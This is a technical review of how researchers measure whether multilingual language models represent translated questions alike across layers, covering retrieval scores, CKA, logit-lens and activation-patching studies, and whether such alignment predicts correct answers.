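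A model may also have seen the test sentences, or the translated pairs, during training. Liu and Niehues found that FLORES-200 partly overlaps with the data they used to train models for translation. After that training, Llama 3's average accuracy rose from 51.5 to 55.3 percent, and to 84.5 percent when they also trained it to align languages. They marked both results as potentially inflated. The overlap is unlikely to explain the larger gain, because alignment training on Tatoeba, for another task and other languages, raised accuracy from 39.1 to 73.2 percent. The best safeguard is a small set of newly written and translated questions. If a model is much less accurate on these than on equally difficult published questions, it has probably memorised some of the published ones.

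### What other measures detect

Researchers also use measures that don't rank candidates. Let sᵢ and tᵢ be the Swahili and English vectors of question i.

- Raw cosine is the average of cos(sᵢ, tᵢ). Any component common to all vectors inflates it.
- Mean-centred cosine first subtracts the average Swahili vector from each sᵢ and the average English vector from each tᵢ. This removes a constant difference between the languages, so it can't show whether one exists. It also doesn't show whether a wrong candidate is closer.
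- Centred kernel alignment, or CKA, compares relations within each language. After the same centring, let Kᵢⱼ be the dot product of Swahili questions i and j, and Lᵢⱼ that of the English ones. Then

  CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² × Σ Lᵢⱼ²)

  which is the cosine similarity of the two tables. It is 1 if the questions have the same pattern of similarities in both languages, even if no question is near its translation.
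- Average neuron-wise correlation, or ANC, takes each coordinate of the hidden state and correlates its Swahili values with its English values across the questions. It then averages these correlations. It detects whether the same coordinates vary in the same way, but not a constant difference between languages.
- The silhouette score by language measures how separate the languages are. For each vector, let a be the average distance to the other vectors in its language and b the average distance to those in the nearest other language. The score is the average of (b − a) / max(a, b). It is close to 1 for separate clusters and around 0 or below for mixed languages, but it ignores which texts are translations.

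Two invented models with three questions each show how much these measures can differ. In both models, the English vectors begin (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1).

In the crowded model, the Swahili vectors start with (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (1, −1), which are the English values rotated by 90 degrees. Every vector in both languages also has a third coordinate of 10. In the separated model, each Swahili vector starts with the same two numbers as the vector for its English translation. The other two coordinates are (5, 0) for every English question and (0, 5) for every Swahili one.

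| Measure | Crowded model | Separated model |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval accuracy, both directions | 0/3 | 3/3 |
| Raw cosine | 0.99 | 0.05 |
| Mean-centred cosine | 0 | 1 |
| CKA | 1 | 1 |
| ANC, over coordinates that vary | 0 | 1 |
| Silhouette score by language | −0.25 | 0.73 |

In the crowded model, the shared coordinate of 10 pushes all cosines close to 1, and the small remaining differences rank the wrong questions first. In the separated model, the language coordinates keep the two languages far apart but barely change the order of the candidates, because they affect every English candidate equally. A model can therefore have high cosines with poor retrieval, or perfect retrieval with clear language clusters.

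The caption study found a real case of the second kind of independence. Removing the direction that separated the languages left retrieval unchanged.

ANC also depends on how the sign of each correlation is treated. *From Unverifiable Domain Text to Cross-Lingual RLVR via Code-Switched Task Synthesis* keeps the sign, whereas Holmström and colleagues use the absolute value. With absolute values, the crowded model's ANC would be 0.5 instead of 0.

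CKA can be high for unrelated representations when the test set is small. For 250 random vectors per language, each with 4,096 independent coordinates, the formula above would give about 0.94. Idris and colleagues avoid this bias with a corrected estimator. Even with this correction, CKA poorly predicted how well training in one African language transferred to another. Its average rank correlation with transfer was 0.10, compared with 0.40 for retrieval accuracy. Holmström and colleagues found no association between CKA and transfer. CKA ranged only from 0.58 to 0.73 across their models, which included OPT, a model with little multilingual ability.

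*When English Isn't the Best Teacher* (2026) provides evidence in CKA's favour from a different setting, in which models see worked examples in one language and then a task in another. CKA tracked their performance much more closely than measures of linguistic similarity did, though the strength of the relationship varied by task and model. In *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders*, however, Bogdanov and Huang (2026) swapped features between languages and found that raising CKA through training does not guarantee interchangeable representations.

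Holmström and colleagues recommend Interlingual Local Overlap, which measures how often, and how widely, the five nearest neighbours of each token's hidden state come from other languages. Its rank correlation with transfer was 0.90 across the 21 models. Like the silhouette score, it measures how mixed the languages are, so it complements a retrieval test on parallel questions but can't replace one.

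### Neuron activations instead of hidden states

Huang and colleagues keep MEXA's scoring but change the vectors. Their method, NeuronXA, uses the neurons in each layer's feed-forward network, the part that processes each token separately. A neuron counts as 1 if its activation is above zero and as 0 otherwise. Averaging over tokens, with more weight on later ones, gives the weighted share of tokens at which each neuron was active. In Llama 3.1 8B, two-way retrieval accuracy changed as follows:

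| Test set and languages | Hidden states | Neuron activations |
|---|---|---|
| FLORES-200, better-resourced | 83.8% | 87.1% |
| FLORES-200, others | 41.0% | 42.2% |
| Tatoeba, better-resourced | 16.9% | 57.8% |
| Tatoeba, others | 10.1% | 32.5% |

The gains were large on Tatoeba but small on FLORES-200. For the less-resourced FLORES-200 languages, hidden states were even slightly better in each direction taken separately.

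On Tatoeba, retrieval accuracy with hidden states for the better-resourced languages was 54.7 percent when searching from other languages into English and 23.9 percent when searching from English. With neuron activations, it was 65.1 and 67.8 percent. Huang and colleagues attribute the imbalance in the hidden states to English having richer representations. Hubs among the non-English sentences, meaning sentences that are near neighbors of many others, would produce the same pattern. A margin score, which corrects for hubs, might therefore recover part of the gain from neuron activations while still using the hidden states.

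NeuronXA also correlated more closely with benchmark results across languages. Over seven models and three benchmarks, its average correlation was 0.95, compared with 0.91 for MEXA, 0.93 for ANC and 0.76 for CKA. Its clearest benefit is that the choice of pooling matters less than it does for MEXA. In a larger set of nine models, both methods had a correlation of 0.94 with a plain average over tokens, but with the last token alone, NeuronXA's correlation was 0.95 and MEXA's was 0.78.

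### Controls to report

- **Shuffled pairs.** Match each Swahili question with a random English one and recompute every measure, as *Improving Lexical Difficulty Prediction with Context-Aligned Contrastive Learning and Ridge Ensembling* (2026) does for cosine similarity. Retrieval accuracy should fall to about 1/N. For the other measures, the result is the baseline.
- **Same-language paraphrases.** Reword each English question in English and retrieve the original from the same number of candidates. If this reaches only 85 percent, a Swahili score of 82 percent is close to what the pooling method allows.
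- **Near-miss candidates.** Add English copies of each question with one number changed, and copies with the same numbers in different roles. For the mango question, Asha could start with 3 mangoes and buy 5 bags of 2, which makes 13. Merely exchanging the 2 and the 3 would leave the answer at 11. With three such copies and the true translation as the only candidates, chance accuracy is 25 percent.
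- **Text overlap.** Give the accuracy that shared digits and names achieve without a model.
- **Hub counts.** Give the largest number of questions that retrieve the same candidate, and the accuracy before and after correction.

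## Where in the network translated questions match

Retrieval accuracy is typically low at the input, highest in the middle layers and lower again near the output. At layer 0, the input embeddings, each token has a fixed vector that does not depend on the surrounding tokens. The two versions of the mango question share little there except "Asha" and the digits, so any accuracy above chance comes mostly from such overlaps. Accuracy rises as later layers combine the words into larger units.

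Models have different numbers of layers, so it helps to compare them by relative depth. Layer 16 of 32 and layer 14 of 28, for example, are both halfway. The height of a curve's peak is the best match the model reaches, and the peak's width shows how many layers could use that match. If the curve stays near zero throughout, its highest point may just be noise.

Liu and Niehues drew such curves for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, which has 32 layers, and the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5, which has 28, averaging over all pairs of their 35 languages. Llama's curve is higher, but both peak in the middle layers at an average accuracy below 50 percent. Liu and Niehues treat layer 16 as Llama's middle and don't single out one peak layer. Training Llama on a specific task barely changed its curve, whether the data was in English alone or in five languages.

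Low-resource languages score less than half the overall average. In a test of Qwen 2.5 on 20 languages, many of the low-resource ones had 0 percent accuracy. An average curve with a modest peak can therefore combine languages that match well with others that hardly match at any depth, so plotting each language separately is useful.

There are three main explanations for the peak. The middle layers might turn every language into something like English, which would make translations match. They might instead use a form that belongs to no particular language. Or languages might have so much structure in common that any model that predicts text well develops similar representations, even if it never sees a second language. A peak is compatible with all three explanations, so a retrieval curve isn't enough to tell which is right.

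### English in the middle layers

The best-known evidence for an English pivot comes from the logit lens. At the last layer, a model multiplies its hidden state h by a matrix U, which has one row per vocabulary token, and turns the resulting scores into probabilities:

p = softmax(Uh)

The logit lens applies the same calculation to a hidden state from an earlier layer, to see which words it already favours.

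Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, used it on Llama-2, whose training data was 89.7 percent English. In one task, the prompt listed four French words with their Chinese translations and then a fifth French word, such as *fleur*, for the model to translate. They chose Chinese words that were single tokens and had single-token English equivalents, which let them read off the probabilities of 花 and "flower" directly. The 80 layers of the largest model fell into three phases:

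| Layers | Uncertainty about the next token | Language favoured |
|---|---|---|
| 1–40 | About 14 bits, close to a random guess | None |
| 41–70 | 1–2 bits | English |
| 71–80 | Low | Chinese |

For thirty layers, Llama-2 favoured the English word, even though English was neither the source nor the target language. Wendler and colleagues propose that the model works with concepts, and that its vector for the concept of a flower lies closer to the English word than to the Chinese one. They are cautious about concluding that the model translates into English, reasons in English, and translates back, because most of a middle-layer state points in directions that have little effect on the probability of any word, and the logit lens cannot detect those directions.

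Later work found that the strength of the English signal depends on the model. *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (2025) reports that Aya-23-35B, the most multilingual model it compares, routes the fewest words through English, and Gemma-2-27b, the least multilingual, routes the most. Part of the effect comes from words spelled the same in English and the other language, such as "water" in Dutch.

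The signal also depends on the probe. Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026), in *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, applied several probes to the same hidden states, including the logit lens and the tuned lens, which first applies a learned correction that predicts the final hidden state from the current one. They also used a cluster probe, which doesn't use words. It fits a cluster of hidden states for each language and identifies which cluster a new state belongs to. Between half and three quarters of the way through Llama 3.1, the logit lens still gave a strong English signal, while the cluster probe already favoured the language of the prompt. In the two models with public training checkpoints, the cluster probe and a word-based probe seldom agreed on the dominant language at any stage of training.

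Bayazit and colleagues can't say which probe is right, because there is no independent record of which language a model is "really" using. The tuned lens may hide a real intermediate step in English, because it is trained to predict the final, non-English word. Still, a logit-lens plot alone is no longer enough to support the claim that a model thinks in English.

### What changes when researchers swap hidden states

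Activation patching gives causal evidence by copying a hidden state from one run into another and checking whether the output changes. Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, looked for sentences that a model translates well in one direction and badly in another. They copied the state at the last token of the prompt from the good run into the bad one, one layer at a time. As controls, they used the state from a good translation of a different sentence and the average state over all good translations.

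In Gemma 3 4B, patches taken from translations into English began to switch the output to English around layer 16. Control patches did this just as well as patches from the matching sentence, so the switch did not depend on the sentence's meaning. One layer later, translation quality began to depend on which sentence the patch came from. In pairs of runs with the same target language, a patch from the matching sentence raised chrF++, a measure of overlap with a reference translation, by 1.8 points, while a patch from another sentence lowered it by 2.4.

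The result was sharper on Belebele's multiple-choice questions. Patching in the state from a language in which the model answered correctly produced 22 percent accuracy at layer 16 and 71 percent at layer 17. With a state from a different question, accuracy levelled off at 26 percent, close to the 25 percent expected from guessing among four options.

Choosing a specific language other than English took longer. The same order appeared in all three models, though in Llama the first two stages overlapped more:

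| | Gemma 3 4B | Qwen3.5 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of layers | 34 | 32 | 32 |
| Patch can switch the output to English | 16 | 18 | 13 |
| Patch can transfer content | 17 | 19 | 14 |
| Patch can select another target language | 24 | 28 | 24 |

These results support a weak version of the pivot. English is a default in the middle layers, but it behaves like a general setting that the model can represent separately from the content. If the model first translated each sentence into English words, language and content should appear together. However, Qian and Scherrer changed only the last token's state, and the content may have been present in earlier layers at other tokens. A retrieval curve based on an average over all tokens could therefore peak before layer 17 without contradicting their results.

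### A shared space that still marks the language

If the middle layers use a form common to all languages, a researcher should be able to move a concept from a prompt in one language to a prompt in another. *When Meanings Meet* (2026) reports that this works when the transferred hidden state comes from a layer up to about 14, but becomes unreliable after that. Results from Apertus-8B, one of the most multilingual models that Bayazit and colleagues tested, are evidence against English as the only meeting point. When the cluster probe did not match a hidden state to the prompt's language, it almost always placed it in the cluster of another non-English language.

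Representations shared across languages can still carry information about which language the model is reading. Martins and Dunn (2026), in *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?*, trained a simple classifier to identify about 200 languages from the averaged hidden states of Llama 3.2 1B. Its F1 score was between 0.88 and 0.91 at each of the 16 layers. They also took 400,000 sentences from the European Parliament in Portuguese, Spanish and French, and compared each sentence with the average vector of each language. At layer 8, as at the first and last layers, at least 98 percent of the sentences were closest to their own language's average.

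Martins and Dunn conclude that language organizes the representation space more than content does at every depth. Their test shows that the middle layers still encode language, at least in this small model, but it doesn't show that translations fail to match. A hidden state can record both that a question is in Swahili and that Asha buys two bags of three. In the invented "separated model" of the previous section, for example, the two languages form distinct clusters, yet retrieval is perfect.

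### Deriving the peak from an exact algorithm

In *A Theory of Platonic Representations in Language Models*, Doshi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ask why a shared form should appear in the middle of a network. They construct pairs of artificial languages for which the best way to predict the next token is known, then work out what a network using that method would look like inside.

Each sentence is generated as a tree. A symbol at the top expands into two symbols, each of those into two more, and so on for four levels, which gives 16 tokens. Each level has 16 possible symbols, and each symbol has four possible expansions. The two languages share symbols and rules in the upper part of the tree, which stands for meaning, but use different ones in the lower part, which stands for vocabulary and grammar. The two sentences in a translation pair have the same upper tree, which each language expands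 using its own symbols and rules.

The exact method for predicting the next token is belief propagation. It first climbs the tree, using the tokens seen so far to work out which symbols probably lie above them. If u₁ and u₂ hold the evidence for the two children of a symbol b, the evidence for b is

u(b) = Σ u₁(a₁) × u₂(a₂), summed over the pairs (a₁, a₂) into which b can expand

Suppose b can expand into xy or xz, and c into xw or qy. When x is the only token read so far, b is twice as likely as c, because both of b's expansions start with x and only one of c's does.

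The method then climbs back down towards the next token. For a token or symbol a with sibling a₂, the belief is

d(a) = Σ d(b) × u₂(a₂), summed over the parents b and siblings a₂ that the rules allow together with a

With four levels, this takes seven steps. If the languages share the upper half of the tree, the steps are:

| Step | Result | Symbols |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Beliefs about level 1, going up | Specific to the language |
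| 2–3 | Beliefs about levels 2 and 3, going up | Shared |
| 4–5 | Beliefs about levels 3 and 2, going down | Shared |
| 6–7 | Beliefs about level 1, then the next token | Specific to the language |

A network that performs one step per layer will represent translations most similarly in its middle layers. The similarity won't be perfect, because the later layers need the earlier language-specific results, so the network has to carry them through the middle. Doshi and colleagues found the same pattern in ordinary eight-layer transformers trained on the artificial languages. Olmo 3 7B, an open language model, produced a similar curve for English and Polish.

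The theory could also explain why low-resource languages match poorly. Networks learn the lowest-level rules first, so with too little text in a language, a network may never learn enough of its rules to reach the shared symbols. In the experiments, similarity between the two languages grew steadily as the rarer one made up more of the training data.

The theory also predicts that translations should look more alike if we remove from each layer whatever a linear formula can predict from the layer before, because a layer carries old language-specific results along with its new ones. This held across most layers of Olmo 3 and Mistral 7B, for English paired with Polish and with Romanian. It is stronger evidence for the theory than the shape of the curve, which researchers knew before they built the theory.

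### Similar shape is not yet a retrieval match

To compare two languages, Doshi and colleagues use information imbalance. For each sentence n, they find its nearest neighbour j in language A, and look up the rank r of the translation of j among the neighbours of n in language B. With N sentences,

Δ(A → B) = (2/N²) × Σ r

The result is close to 0 if the two languages have the same pattern of neighbours, and about 1 if the patterns are unrelated. Like CKA, the measure compares the shapes formed by each language's vectors, without directly comparing a vector from one language with a vector from the other. The result can therefore be close to 0 even when the two languages' vectors point in quite different directions.

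Retrieval by cosine depends on the directions of the representations. For simplicity, the network that Doshi and colleagues construct from belief propagation keeps the two languages in separate coordinates, so every cosine between a sentence and a translation would be 0. Retrieval would fail at every layer, even where the shapes of the representations agree best. The theory alone therefore does not explain the curves of Liu and Niehues.

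In the experiments, that extra ingredient was text that mixes languages. The researchers trained a simple classifier to read a shared symbol from hidden states in one language, then tested it on the other. It did poorly without mixed sentences, however much data the transformer had seen. It could succeed when they were included, and the amount of training data needed was inversely proportional to the share of mixed text.

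Without mixing, the transformers could use a shortcut that moved the peak in similarity to the second-to-last layer. The peak returned to the middle when the researchers replaced about a tenth of the lower branches with their counterparts from the other language. It also appeared there in grammars where a symbol could have two or three children, which is closer to real syntax. A peak in the middle therefore depends on how the model has to make its predictions as well as on shared meaning.

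### Models that learned only one language

*Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (Zhou, Salhan and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea of convergence directly by comparing models that each learned a single language. Its main experiments use Goldfish, a family of small models, each with its own vocabulary, parameters and training text. An audit found at most 0.1 percent English in the non-English training data.

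Across 36 language pairs, the average CKA at the last layer was 0.78 for true translations. It fell to 0.17 when one side was shuffled so that each sentence was paired with an unrelated one. For the English-Swahili pair, the middle-layer values were 0.82 for true translations and 0.24 for shuffled pairs. The gap also appeared in five models of about a billion parameters from different research groups, with averages of 0.71 for true translations and 0.18 for shuffled pairs.

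The models had similar shapes but different coordinates. Searching for translations directly gave 0.2 percent accuracy. Zhou and colleagues then looked for the rotation, possibly with a reflection, that best turned one model's vectors into the other's. Let each row of X be a sentence vector from one model, and the same row of Y the vector of its translation from the other. They chose the matrix W that minimizes

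‖XW − Y‖², subject to WᵀW = I

The condition on W preserves all lengths and angles, so W can rotate the cloud of vectors but can't stretch it. W was fitted on 80 percent of roughly 5,000 sentence pairs and tested on the rest. Retrieval accuracy at the last layer rose to 88.7 percent. More flexible mappings came closer to the target vectors on average but retrieved only about 81 percent of the translations, probably because they distorted the angles that cosine similarity relies on.

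Retrieval after rotation was best in layers 6 to 8 of 12, reaching 98.1 percent for English and French. CKA stayed almost flat across the layers, and in a comparison with models from another family it was lowest in the middle. That fits the theory less well. Doshi and colleagues avoid CKA because it reflects the overall layout of the data more than which points are neighbours, but the CKA results still show that similarity does not peak in the middle layers on every measure.

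The rotated states also carried usable information. The researchers gave the German model a prompt about one country's capital and replaced its hidden states for the country with rotated states for another country from the English model. In 85 percent of cases, the German model then gave a higher probability to the other country's capital. Across five target languages, the figure ranged from 66 to 85 percent, compared with 76 to 98 percent for states from the target model itself and about 50 percent for random vectors. A higher probability is a weaker result than a changed answer. The researchers also picked the starting layer that worked best for each language, which inflates the percentages somewhat.

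Convergence can therefore explain why a common form is available to a multilingual model, but not why Swahili and English vectors lie close together without a rotation. They more likely do so because one network was trained on both languages, especially on text that mixes them. The common form would then lie nearer to English words because English dominates the training data. If so, the three explanations mostly account for different things, and only the literal version of the pivot, in which the model translates into English and starts again from the translation, looks doubtful.

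### Why the match falls near the output

The hidden state at the last layer is used only to set the probabilities of the next token, so it has to differ between two translations of a question if the model is to respond to each in its own language. Suppose the model has just read the mango question and is about to start its reasoning trace with "Two bags" in English or "Mifuko miwili" in Swahili. If the final hidden states of the two runs were identical, the probabilities of the first word would be too, and the model could not reliably begin each trace in the right language.

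Averaging over the question doesn't avoid this. At every token of the Swahili question, the last layer predicts the next Swahili token, so the average mostly summarizes upcoming Swahili words. The depth at which specific languages emerge also fits this explanation. Chinese overtook English in the last ten of Llama-2's 80 layers, and Qian and Scherrer's patches could select a specific non-English language only after 71 to 88 percent of the network.

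The fall would happen whether both traces multiplied two by three or one of them added five and two by mistake. A fall is more informative where the next token should be the same in both runs. If a model reasons in English whatever the input language, its last state before the trace has to favour English words in both runs, so a steep fall there could not be explained by the output language. Similarly, if one state just before the final number favours 11 and the other favours 10, they differ on the answer rather than on which language to write in.

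## Whether question alignment predicts correct answers

A model tends to score better in languages that match English well than in languages that match it poorly. It doesn't follow that the model answers a particular Swahili question correctly because its hidden states for that question match the English ones. The claim about languages can hold when the claim about single questions is false, as in this invented example with 100 parallel questions:

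| | German | Swahili |
|---|---|---|
| Questions that match their English version | 80, of which 72 answered correctly | 30, of which 18 answered correctly |
| Questions that don't match | 20, of which 18 answered correctly | 70, of which 42 answered correctly |
| Retrieval accuracy | 80% | 30% |
| Answer accuracy | 90% | 60% |

German has higher alignment and accuracy than Swahili. But the model answers 90 percent of the German questions and 60 percent of the Swahili questions correctly, whether or not they match their translations, so within each language a match does not help predict a correct answer. A common cause, such as the amount of training text, could produce this pattern by improving alignment and accuracy separately.

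When the two languages are pooled, the model answers 90 of the 110 matching questions correctly (82 percent) and 60 of the 90 others (67 percent). This 15-point gap comes entirely from the different mix of languages in the two groups, so a test of whether alignment predicts correct answers to individual questions has to compare questions within one language.

### Predicting accuracy in a language

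MEXA, the two-way retrieval score, needs only about 100 parallel sentences per language, so it would save a lot of work if it could stand in for a benchmark. Kargaran and colleagues compared it with accuracy on Belebele in 116 languages, and on m-MMLU and m-ARC in just over 30. The latter two are machine-translated exam questions, on academic subjects and on science. With the default settings, the correlations across languages, averaged over nine models, were:

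| Benchmark | MEXA from FLORES-200 | MEXA from the Bible |
|---|---|---|
| Belebele | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| m-MMLU | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| m-ARC | 0.94 | 0.90 |

MEXA's correlation with accuracy averages 0.90 overall, so a straight line would account for roughly four fifths of the variance in accuracy between languages. Raw cosine similarity correlates less strongly with Belebele accuracy, at 0.77 in Gemma 1 and 0.65 in Llama 1, compared with 0.93 and 0.84 for MEXA.

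Alignment with English helps a model answer questions in other languages only to the extent that the model can answer them in English. Mistral 0.3 and Gemma 1 score about the same on Belebele in English (84 and 85 percent), but Gemma is better aligned, with an average best-layer MEXA score of 0.59 compared with Mistral's 0.47, and it averages 56 percent in other languages compared with Mistral's 45. Llama 2 is better aligned than OLMo 1.7 (0.25 compared with 0.20), but it scores only 48 percent in English, compared with OLMo's 77, and does slightly worse in the other languages.

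To estimate accuracy in a language, Kargaran and colleagues therefore multiply its MEXA score by the model's English accuracy. For questions with four options, they suggest this line as a reference:

estimated accuracy = 1/4 + 3/4 × MEXA × English accuracy

The line used to estimate accuracy from alignment gives a language with no alignment 25 percent, the accuracy expected from guessing. For Llama 3.1 8B, the average best-layer score is 0.65 and English accuracy on Belebele is 88 percent, so the line gives an average of 68 percent for the other languages. Their actual average is 57 percent. The line also gives a perfectly aligned language 91 percent, which is higher than English. Fitting a line to languages with known accuracy is better, and Kargaran and colleagues recommend it when data from both high-resource and low-resource languages is available.

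### Whether English is enough as the reference

Newer models give less uniform results. Al Ali and colleagues measured how strongly alignment with English correlates with Belebele accuracy across languages in six models. With the best alignment score for each model, the correlation reached 0.97 in the base version of Ministral 3 but only 0.70 in the base version of Gemma 3. These figures are somewhat optimistic because the researchers picked the best score for each model after seeing the results. They also warn that Belebele and their alignment sentences cover the same domain, which may inflate the correlations.

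Translation is a better test of whether English is enough, because a translation from Swahili to Hindi need not involve English at all. For each target language, Al Ali and colleagues asked which alignment best predicted translation quality, measured by chrF++. One candidate was the source language's alignment with English, and the other was its direct alignment with the target language. The best correlations were:

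| Model | Source with English | Source with target |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B, base | 0.82 | 0.59 |
| Qwen3 14B, instruction-tuned | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| Gemma 3 12B, base | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| Gemma 3 12B, instruction-tuned | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| Ministral 3 14B, base | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| Ministral 3 14B, instruction-tuned | 0.63 | 0.43 |

Alignment with English predicted correct answers better than direct alignment did in every model except the base version of Gemma 3. Adding direct alignment raised the correlation by about 0.05 in the two Gemma models and by almost nothing in the others.

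This comparison leaves out the target language's own alignment with English, which is constant when the target is fixed. Comparing different targets by chrF++ would be misleading, because one Chinese character, for example, carries more information than one Latin letter. For a source sentence x and the model's translation y, Al Ali and colleagues therefore used

log (p(y | x) / p(y))

averaged over the tokens of the translation. It measures how much more probable the translation becomes once the model has seen the source. In the combination of alignments that best predicted this quantity, direct alignment received between 0 and 12 percent of the weight. English is thus enough for most pairs, except close relatives.

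Al Ali and colleagues see this as new evidence that models use English as a pivot. It is stronger evidence that alignment predicts performance than that models pivot through English. A language's alignment with English may just reflect the model's proficiency in that language, and a model that is proficient in both languages will translate better between them whether or not it pivots through English.

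### A yes-or-no match for each question

To test the claim about single questions, researchers need a measure of alignment for each one. Ravisankar, Han and Carpuat (2025), in *Can you map it to English?*, devised the Discriminative Alignment Index, or DALI, for multiple-choice questions. Let eᵢ be the hidden state at the last token when the model reads the English question followed by option i, and fᵢ the corresponding state in the other language. Then

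DALI = 1 if cos(eᵢ, fᵢ) > cos(eᵢ, fⱼ) for every i and every j ≠ i, and 0 otherwise

Retrieval on a whole test set measures whether the vector identifies the right question. DALI checks whether it also separates the options, which is closer to what answering requires. If all the cosines were independent random numbers, a question with two options would pass DALI one time in four, and a question with four options one time in 256.

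A stricter version, DALIst, also requires the matched pairs to be more similar than different options in the same language, so that cos(eᵢ, fᵢ) has to exceed cos(eᵢ, eⱼ) and cos(fᵢ, fⱼ) as well. An Italian item from XCOPA, a test in which the model picks the more likely cause or effect of an event from two options, shows how much this changes:

| Pairs compared | Cosines |
|---|---|
| Same option, different languages | 0.766 and 0.770 |
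| Different options, different languages | 0.762 and 0.758 |
| Different options, same language | 0.938 and 0.984 |

DALI is 1, although the narrowest margin is only 0.004. DALIst is 0, because two texts in one language that differ only in their endings are far more alike than any two texts in different languages. DALIst was 0 for almost every XCOPA item. On XStoryCloze, where the model chooses between two endings for a short story, too many items passed DALI. At layer 14 of Llama 3.1 8B, 92.9 percent of the Hindi items passed DALI and 64.9 percent passed DALIst. When nearly every question passes a measure, or nearly every question fails it, the measure can't do much to separate right answers from wrong ones.

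Shared digits would make DALI even easier to pass, for example if the options for the mango question were "11" and "10".

Ravisankar and colleagues also used a third measure, which applies MEXA's two-way test to the questions without their options. This measure has many more wrong candidates, so a question is less likely to pass by chance, but it can't detect whether the model distinguishes the options.

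### Why the two versions of the study differ

The 2025 version compared questions that Llama 3.1 8B answered correctly in both languages with questions it answered correctly only in English. Leaving out questions the model got wrong in English removes many that were too hard. The paper then tested whether more questions matched in the group answered correctly in both languages, using the layer with the highest overall alignment.

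On Belebele, questions were more likely to pass DALI when the model answered them correctly in the language being tested. This held in 75 of 81 languages, and in Chinese the difference was 13 percentage points. On XStoryCloze and XCOPA, there was no clear difference. Across languages, however, DALI correlated with accuracy on all three benchmarks, at 0.84 on Belebele, 0.92 on XStoryCloze and 0.54 on XCOPA, although XStoryCloze covered only ten languages and XCOPA only eight. These two benchmarks therefore resemble the invented German and Swahili example, with a correlation across languages but no clear difference within them.

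Ravisankar and colleagues suggested that alignment helps with reading comprehension because that depends on finding information, while other factors overshadow alignment in tasks that need reasoning. They checked whether Belebele's four answer options explained the difference by recomputing DALI with three options and with two, and the effect remained. They called alignment necessary but not sufficient, but the evidence does not support "necessary", because models correctly answered many questions that did not pass the alignment test.

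The version published a year later, by Ravisankar, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Can you map it to English?*, reaches a more positive conclusion. The definitions of the measures are the same, but much else changed:

| | 2025 version | 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 8B, its instruction-tuned version and Aya 23 8B |
| Languages on Belebele | 81 | The 7 that Llama 3.1 supports and the benchmark includes |
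| How the model answers | After five worked examples | By giving one answer letter the highest score |
| Result for single questions | Clear difference only on Belebele | Positive difference in 30 of 33 comparisons, 8 of them significant |
| Activation patching | None | Llama 3.1 8B |

The 33 comparisons for Llama 3.1 8B come from three alignment measures and eleven combinations of language and benchmark. Eight showed significant differences at the 5 percent level: four on Belebele, four on XStoryCloze and none on XCOPA. Chance alone would produce one or two. But the three measures use the same questions and partly overlap, so the evidence is weaker than it would be from 33 separate tests.

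The main change is on XStoryCloze, in Hindi and Spanish. The researchers changed both the languages and the way of getting answers, so we can't tell which was responsible. The sharp contrast between reading and reasoning now looks doubtful, since choosing a story's ending requires more than finding a fact in a passage.

Guessing may explain some of what remains. Llama 3.1 8B answered 57.6 percent of the Thai XCOPA questions correctly, where guessing would give 50 percent. Suppose the model answers some questions reliably and picks one of the two options at random on the rest. It then answers about 15 percent reliably and gets another 42 percent right by chance, so chance accounts for nearly three quarters of its correct answers. The same calculation gives about a quarter for Thai on Belebele, where questions have four options and the model got 55.4 percent right. If most correct answers are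 right by chance, they would hardly differ in alignment from the wrong ones, even if alignment mattered a great deal.

Even a reliable difference within one language wouldn't prove that poor alignment causes errors. The 2025 version lists question difficulty, length and subject as possible confounders. A question with rare Swahili words could be harder to match to its translation and harder to answer.

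### Replacing a hidden state to correct an answer

Activation patching addresses this problem by changing the hidden state directly. Ravisankar and colleagues ran it on questions that Llama 3.1 8B answered correctly in English but wrongly in another language. They wrote each question as a multiple-choice prompt with the same answer letters in both languages, so the last two tokens had the same role in each. They then copied the English hidden state at one of these tokens into the other-language run, one layer at a time. They counted a patch as successful if the correct letter then had the highest score.

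The English state may encode little more than "the answer is B", so the researchers also patched in the state from an unrelated English question with the same correct answer letter as a control.

For 148 Italian questions from Belebele, patching the second-to-last token had little effect before layer 14. At layer 14, patching from the matching English question corrected 68.9 percent of the answers, 41.2 percentage points more than the control. After layer 25, patches at this token lost most of their effect, probably because the relevant information had already reached the last token. At the last token, the success rate rose steeply from layer 16 and reached about 100 percent at the final layer. That final figure means little because replacing the last token's state at the final layer just substitutes the English output.

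The patterns were similar in other languages. In French, the model was also more confident in answers corrected by a matching question than in those corrected by a control.

DALI and patching can give conflicting results, as they do for one Hindi item from XStoryCloze. Caroline, a medical student, fails a test by one point and keeps studying hard. The model must choose between an ending where she gives up and one where she later passes. The item passes DALI but not DALIst, and only a patch to the last token at layer 30 corrects the answer. Ravisankar and colleagues conclude that DALI misclassified this question as aligned.

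These experiments show that the middle-layer state from the English run contains question-specific information that is enough to correct many answers. They don't show that the Italian run failed because of misunderstanding the question. By the second-to-last token, the English run has processed the question and all the options, and may already have computed which option is right. The control rules out the possibility that the patch transfers only the answer's letter, but the patch could still transfer the answer's content. A patch carrying the conclusion "she later passed the test" could correct a run that had understood the story but reasoned badly.

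Patching also replaces the whole state at one token, so it doesn't show how much accuracy would improve if training made the Italian and English states slightly more similar. In long reasoning traces, the model has more chances to go wrong after reading the question, and the link between alignment and correct answers seems to vary by language. Liu and colleagues found that in mid-resource languages, hidden states were closer to the English ones mainly on problems the model solved, but this pattern was absent in high-resource languages.

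### Larger models and separate regions for each language

Alignment can also be related to whether a model gives the same answer in two languages. Logit-lens results on multiple-choice questions link inconsistent answers to processing in language-specific subspaces, which are regions of the hidden space that a model uses mainly for one language. When the model processes a question in a region shared between languages, its answers agree more often and it makes fewer errors.

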